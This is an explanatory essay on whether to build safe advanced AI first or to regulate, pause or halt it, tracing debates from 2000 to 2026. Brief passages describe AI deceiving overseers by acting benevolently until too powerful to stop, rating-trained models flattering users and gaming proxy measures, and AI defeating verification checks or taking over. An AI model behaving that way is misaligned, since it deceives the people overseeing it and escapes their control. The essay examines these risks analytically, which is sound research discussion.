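# Building Safe Advanced AI First, or Regulating, Delaying or Halting It

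## The choice and what it depends on

Since 2000, people who think that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have disagreed about what to do. Some say that a careful group should build it before a careless one does. Others want governments to regulate it, all developers to wait, or nobody to build it. *Powerful AI* here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond any human.

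An AI system could cause the catastrophe they fear without hating anyone. People need scarce resources to live, and a far more capable system might have other uses for those resources. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) made this argument, which is the usual one, on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute called their version of this aim *Friendly AI*, meaning AI whose goals stay good for humanity while it improves itself.

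As of December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly favour slowing down or shared limits, but their companies still compete to build stronger systems. Both are *frontier companies*, meaning companies that train the most capable models of their time. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to check that companies comply. In September, the White House reached an accord with technology executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

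### Four courses

One option is for a safety-minded group to build powerful AI with a safe design before less careful groups build theirs, in the hope that its system will protect people from worse ones or that rivals will copy its methods. An early form of this *case for being first* appears in the 2010 paper. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had suggested restricting such technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that AI's benefits, and the competitive edge it gives, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, and they chose to promote Friendly AI instead.

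Anthropic makes a related but milder argument for a *race to the top*, in which one company's safety practices push its competitors to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he concedes that the method works better for a company at the front of the field, and that such a company speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives this concession more weight than the denial. He replies that Anthropic is running both races and so induces its rivals to run both.

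Under regulation, developers can keep building advanced AI, but a government sets the terms, such as licences, safety tests and outside audits. A national law applies to every developer in the country, careful or not, but not to developers abroad.

In a *coordinated pause*, or delay by agreement, several developers or states together stop *capability research*, the work that makes AI able to do more, for a time. They continue *safety research*, the work that makes AI safer. A developer that stops or holds back while others continue is making a *unilateral pause*. *Pacing*, a word AI companies have used since September 2026, is weaker than a coordinated pause because it only slows capability progress so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly says that pacing does not mean an end to training new models.

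A *halt* is a ban on building systems above some level, with no fixed end date. In the debate of 2000, people used the word *relinquishment*, meaning the choice not to develop a technology. A halt need not be permanent. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until the world has dealt with the catastrophic risks.

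People mix these courses. For example, the same draft lists racing ahead while slowing one's opponents, and a joint global project, which would make being first a shared effort. Which course or mixture looks sensible depends largely on five factual questions.

### Will someone build powerful AI anyway?

If advanced AI will be built anyway, a cautious group that stays out changes only who builds it. Amodei applies this reasoning to Anthropic, arguing that abstaining either gives up AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

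Advocates of a halt agree that if a single developer stops, others will carry on. The draft treaty is based on the premise that the same would happen if only cautious parties stopped, so it has to cover every country. It starts from the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Advocates of a halt and those who favor building safe AI first disagree about whether governments could stop everyone.

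Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that AI development is inevitable. He argues that new technologies follow money, and that regulation changes what is profitable. That seems right about companies, but less clearly right about states, which may want powerful AI for military reasons whether or not it is profitable.

### Does the first builder gain lasting control?

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. The usual reason to expect one is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. A very fast form of this is an *intelligence explosion*, an idea that Yudkowsky and colleagues trace to I. J. Good in 1965. In their view, progress speeds up because each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but slows down because the easiest improvements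 are made first. They suspected that the first effect would be stronger, partly because there might be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies of an AI. Amodei now thinks that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, and that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) illustrates the link between speed and control with a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Because better AI speeds up the research, the first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival on the same path six months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished.

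But rivals also learn from the leader. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the frontier. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. A leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its raw lead suggests before a rival catches up. The inputs are illustrative, and many come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan does not offer them as estimates of any country's position.

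*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the benefit of coming first as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The closer the advantage is to 1, the more each party stands to lose by waiting. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uncertainty about a rival's progress is enough to push a player towards early deployment, even if the player doesn't know that the rival is close.

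### Would a careful builder's system be safer?

The case for being first holds only if the answer is yes and the careful builder stays careful while hurrying. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

They hoped that careful designers might obtain guarantees about what a system is trying to do, even without guarantees about the result. For example, nobody can tell in advance whether the chess computer Deep Blue will beat a champion, but someone who inspects it can see that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Watching the system's behavior would not be enough, since an unsafe AI might act benevolently until it was too powerful to stop.

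Amodei's confidence is more practical. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the safeguards developers install, how they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he thinks the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" for what comes next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and argues that no one should proceed, because alignment research is too immature and the problem too hard.

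The disagreement is mainly about whether a careful company's system would be safe enough. Someone can believe that it would be much less dangerous than a careless company's and still want neither to exist. The draft treaty treats even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable.

### Does extra time make AI safer?

Amodei says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say how the extra time would be used. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

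Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models a similar idea. Safety work proceeds at a moderate rate until a system capable of AGI exists. Researchers can then test the system itself, and they learn very fast for weeks or months. Good progress continues for roughly another year before returns diminish. On these assumptions, a pause just before deployment improves safety far more than an equally long pause years earlier. Bostrom also finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon falls, and that very slow progress does too because waiting achieves so little. But if the initial risk is very high and research can hardly reduce it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

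Delay has its own dangers. Gan separates the hazard of moving to a stronger model from the hazard of keeping a model of a given strength in use, which accumulates monthly. A slower developer knows more when it reaches each level, but spends longer there. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Even if research reduces the hazard this much, a developer may not have time to do enough of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer that promises both to keep risk under a ceiling and to finish before its lead ends. In one scenario, the developer needs 35.5 months of safety learning but has a 12-month lead.

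The value of waiting also depends on whose lives one counts. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Someone who gives weight to future generations can accept far longer delays on the same facts.

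### Can a halt be verified?

*Verification* means checking that the parties to an agreement or promise are keeping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, and sets out six layers of possible checks. Most schemes start with computer chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

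Gan asks how long such a deal could last. Computing power keeps growing while research is paused (in the scenario, it doubles every six months), so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started at the outset, but only 5.74 months if it started after two years. Because the other side would have less time to respond, monitoring has to become closer as the pause goes on, and eventually it costs more than cooperation is worth. Under Gan's assumptions this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

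These dates rest on assumed payoffs and would change if the assumptions did. The direction of the effect depends less on those assumptions, as long as chip production continues. Gan's arithmetic also leaves out a second worry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat, and that research on some of them has to begin early.

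### Which answers favour which course

| Question | "Yes" favours | "No" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone build powerful AI anyway? | Being first; regulation | Halt |
| Does the first builder gain lasting control? | Being first | Regulation; agreed delay |
| Would a careful builder's system be safer? | Being first; regulation that demands equal care | Halt |
| Does extra time make AI safer? | Agreed delay | Building soon, or a halt if the risk is very high |
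| Can a halt be verified? | Agreed delay; halt | Being first; regulation at home |

No row settles the matter by itself. The case for being first requires the first three answers to all be yes. If the first builder gains no lasting control, for instance, a careful group may succeed completely and a careless one may still finish a few months later, unless the careful group's methods have spread by then. A halt depends heavily on verification, because a ban that some parties can secretly break gives them the lead.

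People's answers can also change, and their positions change with them. Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023, but by 2026 he wanted to slow down, largely because he now saw a use for the time. In 2010 Yudkowsky preferred building Friendly AI to a treaty, but he and Nate Soares have since argued for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom describes them both as extremely pessimistic about aligning a superintelligence. A person can even hold different positions on different stages of development. For many settings of his model, Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

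### When to build it, and who should own it

Writers on all sides tend to conflate when to build powerful AI with who should own and control it. Someone could want it built soon but controlled by a joint international project, or want to wait twenty years and be content for a private company to own it.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has raised a version of this problem himself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because of their data centres, expertise and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *People must remain in control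 of the future* describes competition as one of the things that help prevent a concentration of power.

That protection weakens if the first builder gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the competition then ends. In that case, deciding who builds first also means deciding who governs, and a group that asks the public to trust its safety work is also asking to be trusted with that power. A halt only postpones the question of who owns advanced AI.

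## 2000 to 2003: giving the technology up, regulating it, or building it first

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun, brought the dispute to a wide public in April 2000 with his article in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The article discusses three technologies together: genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) and nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. He thought they were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves, so one accident or attack could keep spreading, and because a small group could use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent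 robot.

Joy considered defences but rejected them. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous ones. Joy replied that this shield might itself attack living things, and that shields against robots would have similar problems. He thought the only realistic course left was relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as certain products.

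Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Creating these weapons would take enormous effort, but other countries and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer if it never created them. The same reasoning applies to AI if rivals can easily copy the leader. But the precedent is weaker than he made it sound. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing it.

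Joy called verification a difficult but not unsolvable problem. He argued that forbidden activities are harder to detect the more they resemble permitted ones. Nuclear weapons work was easier to monitor because tests release measurable radioactivity and governments could do the research in national laboratories. Companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and Joy expected strong resistance. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

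Joy feared a race above all, because races are hard to end. American physicists had started the atomic bomb project out of fear that Hitler would build a bomb first, yet continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum.

### Replies to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued that if responsible people abandoned a broad field, the work would go underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also argued that people with cancer would lose treatments, and that a country that stopped would commit "economic suicide". Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, combined with regulation and police surveillance. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build anything that can copy itself in the wild,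 or could make every copy depend on instructions from a secure central server.

Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Defences had kept the damage they did to less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by saying that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. That may be true, but an intense response only helps if there is time to make one. His examples of fine-grained relinquishment also all concern things that replicate. He gives none for intelligence, and it is much harder to say which narrow piece of AI research is dangerous.

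Others objected that Joy was asking for judgments nobody could make. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos as saying that people can't tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. He also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter. The futurist Max More went further in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), calling relinquishment unethical and saying it wouldn't help people survive.

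*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) criticizes the tunnel vision of technological forecasters, who make one future look unavoidable by leaving out society. Brown and Duguid recall elsewhere that in the 1950s such forecasters promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust timetables, but Joy could have answered that relinquishment is itself one way a society shapes its technology.

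Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with Kurzweil about the dangers. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Bill Joy again*, he wrote that the threats were "more or less real" and that Joy's remedies were unworkable.

### Yudkowsky's comparisons

Yudkowsky's full answer is in section 6 of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his book-length account of how the Singularity Institute hoped to design a benevolent AI. He starts from the premise that no society can stand still, so a policy has to choose between changes rather than try to prevent change. He says that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable choose badly. They may prefer a supposed 5% chance of escaping risk entirely, with a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, to the certainty of a 20% risk. The first option carries a total risk of about 86%.

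Yudkowsky then compared AI with other dangerous technologies. An AI with good goals could refuse to do harm, which a nanomachine can't. Even a Friendly AI of roughly human ability could help to design defences against nanotechnology while declining to work on weapons, and a far more capable one might remove such dangers altogether. He thought AI intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but his argument for developing AI first didn't depend on this. He argued that success with AI would do more to reduce the risk from nanotechnology than success with nanotechnology would do to reduce the risk from AI.

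His case against delay depends mostly on computers getting faster. More computing power lets less gifted researchers build AI, because brute force can stand in for insight, but it doesn't obviously help anyone make an AI Friendly, which he thought required understanding. He reasoned that anyone able to build AI on the computers of 2001 would be clever enough to handle Friendliness too, but that this would become less likely each year as chips improved. Eventually any good hacker would be able to build AI, and with enough computing power somebody might create it by accident. He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough for any AI at all.

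A careful project would also have to keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky expected that it could, because he thought Friendliness would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, and that differences in money and talent would matter far more. He did want a careful project to hold back its AI's self-improvement for a while, but a shorter lead would leave less time for this.

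He made one exception, for builders with a huge surplus of computing power. They could use directed evolution, which means breeding programs by variation and selection instead of designing them. Making such a system Friendly would be harder and might take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped this work would finish first. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

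Finally, he compared the effects of public approval and disapproval. Approval might bring donations to non-profit projects, which he hoped would be more careful. Disapproval would slow AI research but hardly slow chip development, the opposite of what his earlier argument supported. He also expected public misinformation to peak at the worst possible time.

### Two minuses and a plus

Yudkowsky rated regulation negatively. He thought the main protection was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the safety problem. He expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible to it. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for "unbreakable" restraints like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought rested on a mistaken picture of AI as a rebellious human. He argued that a review board could help only if it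 was more competent than at least one leading project, and he doubted that the benefit to such projects would justify disrupting the others.

Yudkowsky also saw no way to enforce even a correct theory. He argued that an inspector can check whether a self-copying device has encrypted instructions, but not whether the programmers have been honest with themselves about their goals. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who don't understand the idea would write code that only looks modular. He expected politics to slow the improvement of the theory. His last objection, an ethical one, was that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person tries it.

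Yudkowsky also gave relinquishment a minus. Joy kept writing that "we" must give these technologies up, but Yudkowsky thought no such "we" existed. If humanity could unite to do that, he argued, ending world hunger would be easier. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, chips would keep improving and bring AI within reach of non-compliant states, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could stop chips from improving.

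A failed attempt would also do harm by driving projects out of public view, stopping academics from spreading ideas about Friendliness, and giving the lead to groups less likely to care about it. He thought a ban made sense only if delaying a dangerous technology by a few years was worth having a non-compliant group develop it first.

*Selective support* got the plus. It means choosing the technology you want to come first and speeding it up. This can start to have an effect without a majority in Congress, and each new supporter adds to that effect. The Singularity Institute was doing this by running its own project, developing the theory and trying to persuade other projects to use it.

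### Bostrom on order and delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument about order more general in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). He argued that someone will probably break a ban on a commercially valuable technology, and that with something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single violation could destroy humanity. But people can influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. For instance, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with many other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway.

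Bostrom was more willing than Yudkowsky to rely on governments. He thought that if a laboratory had just learned to build nanomachines, and dangerous ones were much easier to make than defences against them, countries should jointly restrict and monitor the technology until the defences were ready. If a country refused to join, the others should put pressure on it and, as a last resort, use force. He didn't apply this reasoning to superintelligence, although a country that carelessly built a superintelligence would put everybody else at risk in much the same way.

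Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people should hasten or delay superintelligence. He argues that if it is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its risks in any case. Superintelligence may deal with the risk from nanotechnology if it arrives first, but if nanotechnology does, people will have to survive the risks of both. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

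Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk. With superintelligence first, the total risk is 30%. With nanotechnology first, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.70, so the total risk is about 34%. But if the extra years of safety research cut the risk from superintelligence to 20%, the total falls to 24%. Hurrying is therefore right only if waiting makes superintelligence little or no safer. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect that, namely that faster chips would put AI in worse hands, but Bostrom's short paper doesn't give one.

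In a second paper from 2003, Bostrom argues that someone who wants the largest total of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed, even though delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. The group of galaxies around ours contains about 10 trillion stars, and each might support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would make up for a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time.

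The calculation gives a different result if only people who are alive now or will exist anyway count. Those people may die of old age while they wait, so Bostrom said that speed and safety both matter on this view (his 2026 paper on timing returns to it). The calculation also doesn't show that a delay would reduce the risk by a percentage point, only how long a delay would be worth accepting if it did.

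### Hibbard asks who will own it

The debate so far had mostly been about which technology should come first. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this overlooked the politics. On 9 May 2003 he posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to two mailing lists. He said the most powerful AIs would be on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on researchers' $5,000 desktop computers. He expected individuals to have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to mean well, but he thought rich organisations would buy their work, hire them or read what they published, and that a government might seize their work.

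These owners would then choose the AI's values, which would be profit for a company and political and military power for a government. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone, through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development. He compared this regulation to the rules on dangerous cars and household chemicals. He also complained that Yudkowsky's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without strict definitions, which left wealthy builders free to define them as they liked.

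Yudkowsky replied the next day, in a thread with the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that somebody who believes AIs just do as they are told will think the big question is who gives the orders. Such a person wouldn't understand AI well enough to take over the world. But with enough computing power they might build an AI anyway, and it wouldn't do what they thought they had told it to do.

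He even said, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who could give an AI any chosen set of values could give it a set that fairly represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that a person with such deep understanding would use it for something "small and mean". He also did not think he could write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them.

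Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics and said he rejected all of them. Hibbard addressed them one at a time in his reply of 11 May 2003.

| Assumption Yudkowsky rejected | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computing and on algorithms. Powerful organisations will get the important algorithms, because nobody keeps such secrets for long. |
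| No AI improves itself rapidly and no single AI comes first. Everyone's improves at about the same rate. | He had not claimed this. His book discusses how AIs evolve and how to train young ones. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He never said that safe AI would be easy to build. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect officials to regulate nuclear energy. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
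| Officials can understand the choices that matter to society, and the public's quarrel with the builders over them outweighs the builders' greater competence. | AIs that maximise profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

Several of these answers reject Yudkowsky's wording more than his point. On the fifth, Hibbard argued that somebody must try to tell whether a design was safe, but he had no method for doing so.

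### One enforceable rule

On 26 May Hibbard said governments had three choices: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, as Hibbard said the Singularity Institute wanted; or allow it and regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, since it would have to stop technological progress worldwide, and politically unlikely, since people would want the benefits. He thought leaving AI unregulated was almost certainly unsafe and also politically impossible, because machines that surprised people with their intelligence would frighten them and politicians would respond. He called regulation the best of a bad set of choices.

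Hibbard expected the first really intelligent machines to be decades away, with years or decades more before the *singularity*, the time when intelligence increases very quickly to very high levels. That would give governments time to act, though he agreed that regulation would come too late if the change happened too fast. He didn't want any regulation while no machine approached real intelligence, because he thought it would do more harm than good.

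Hibbard also answered some of Yudkowsky's objections. He argued that officials wouldn't have to work out a design for themselves, because its designers would have to convince them it was safe. Outlaw projects would be slowed by having to hide large computers and skilled staff, and a government project could have far more money than they did. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", but hoped that democracies, being richer, would build advanced AI first, which makes his plan partly a case for being first.

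Yudkowsky responded by asking Hibbard for "one specific regulation", detailed enough for a government to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said that nobody who had argued for regulation to him had been able to provide one. Hibbard's draft of 29 May 2003 has two parts. The rule itself covers any machine that learns and can do at least *N* operations a second, where Hibbard guessed that *N* should be 10¹⁵. Such a machine's only initial goal must be human happiness, as judged by a program that human experts have trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

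The second part describes a strict and a looser version of enforcement. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when they were being used in large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. The police would use informers, and treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. The looser version would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of regulation and that a cheap new kind of computer could undermine the plan.

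Yudkowsky attacked the rule but said little about its enforcement. He said that a drug could produce all the right expressions, as could vast numbers of microscopic mannequins, and that the AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard answered on 30 May that an intelligent mind would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple love of warmth and milk grows into love of its mother. Hibbard assumed that the AI's goal would grow along with its understanding, but an AI might understand all this and still pursue only what the happiness detector measured.

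Yudkowsky and Hibbard each distrusted the people the other relied on to judge. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that democracy did not make anyone infallible. Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who would enforce its design. Selective support leaves that question open, because the project it favours must either win or persuade all its serious rivals.

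### How the assumptions look in 2026

Hibbard was right about who would build advanced AI. The strongest systems run in data centres that cost billions of dollars and belong to some of the richest companies in the world. He also warned that the dangerous AIs would be those that developed close personal relations with huge numbers of people. Dario Amodei, who runs one of these companies, now has much the same worry. Yudkowsky's lone hacker can't train a frontier model, because these models need ever larger clusters. But Yudkowsky's point applies to any fixed level of ability, since the cost of reaching it falls every year.

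Yudkowsky's exception turned out to be a more accurate prediction of how people would build AI than his main forecast. Developers don't write a model's reasoning by hand. They adjust billions of numbers automatically until the model performs well, which is closer to directed evolution than to the careful design he hoped for. He had said that under those conditions Friendliness could become the largest part of the work and a project that skipped it would win. So his 2001 comparison no longer supports the idea that a careful builder loses little speed.

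The same methods undermine his belief that only a wise person could steer an AI. Companies can train models to follow instructions and company policy fairly reliably, even though they understand only part of what happens inside the models. That gives people reason to compete for control of these systems, even if the control may fail when the systems become much more capable. Hibbard's worry about owners and Yudkowsky's worry about accidents can both be correct, and progress on preventing accidents makes it matter more who owns the systems.

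Hibbard was wrong to say that nobody can reason intelligently about horses without the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, since language models learned to do it mainly from text. Developers now often train models in a way that somewhat resembles his happiness rule. They have people rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then reward the first for answers that the second predicts will score well. Models trained this way tend to flatter users, and some learn to give answers that only look right, which is a mild form of the failure Yudkowsky predicted. But the models also have a good grasp of what people mean by happiness, as Hibbard expected. Nobody has tested whether this understanding would restrain a system powerful enough to ignore its makers.

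Neither man predicted the politics well. Yudkowsky expected any rules to resemble Asimov's laws, but the proposals of recent years mostly concern tests, audits, licences and computing power. Hibbard thought that politicians would never leave intelligent machines unregulated, yet the White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies to police themselves. Yudkowsky's doubt about inspection has held up better, since neither inspectors nor developers can examine an advanced model and certify that its goals are safe. Hibbard's idea of controlling chips has also lasted, and current plans for verification start with chips too, but his numbers are out of date. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and ordinary phones now exceed the limit he suggested for chips on open sale.

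The race between AI and nanotechnology never took place. Joy thought the breakthrough to self-replicating nanomachines was quite likely within 20 years, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI early partly to guard against them. Such machines still don't exist, though engineered diseases and nuclear war are still reasons to want help from a superintelligence. It is also still unclear how fast the final stage of AI development will be. AI has improved over years at several companies at once, much as Hibbard expected, but Amodei now thinks that recursive self-improvement has begun.

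Yudkowsky had lost confidence in part of his argument before he debated Hibbard. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that in late 2002 he saw what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, and realised that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready. He had once told people that if they paused to work on safety, careless projects would beat them. He came to think that people who said this feared losing to a rival more than making a fatal mistake. He also thought that, because he was "not being graded on a curve", even the best project in the field could kill everyone.

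In 2003 this still didn't lead him to ask governments to stop anybody, and he came to support a halt only about two decades later. One reader of the 2008 essay objected to his new position, writing that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it before building AI was unlikely to be first.

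## 2004 to 2014: why one small project might be enough

In 2001 Yudkowsky preferred selective support, which needed only a few determined people to start, but he hadn't shown that a few people could complete it. Over the following decade, he and others argued about whether a single project could determine the outcome for everybody.

### Everyone, most people or one group

Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, drafted by 2006) sorts plans for reducing a global risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy fails if one person or small group defects. A *majoritarian* strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large group, such as the voters in a country or the countries in the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular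 task.

He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, and that relinquishing a technology usually required one. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but a movement needs decades and some luck. The odds look better than they are because history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He considered local strategies the most practical. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

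Which kind could work for AI depends on what a single AI can do. Yudkowsky described four possibilities.

| What AIs can do | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest. | Most developers |
| The first AI can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of bad ones. | One group, at some point |
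| The first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, or protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly. | One group, first and at the first attempt |
| One bad AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more. | Everyone, for ever |

If Friendly AIs can protect people as long as they are in the majority, laws would help. Yudkowsky suggested that governments could make researchers publish their methods for keeping AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs do damage. But if no AI can stop the next project, humanity is doomed, because somebody will eventually build a fatal system. He thought nobody could choose which of these situations to be in, because it depends on what kinds of mind are possible.

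### How the first AI could decide the outcome

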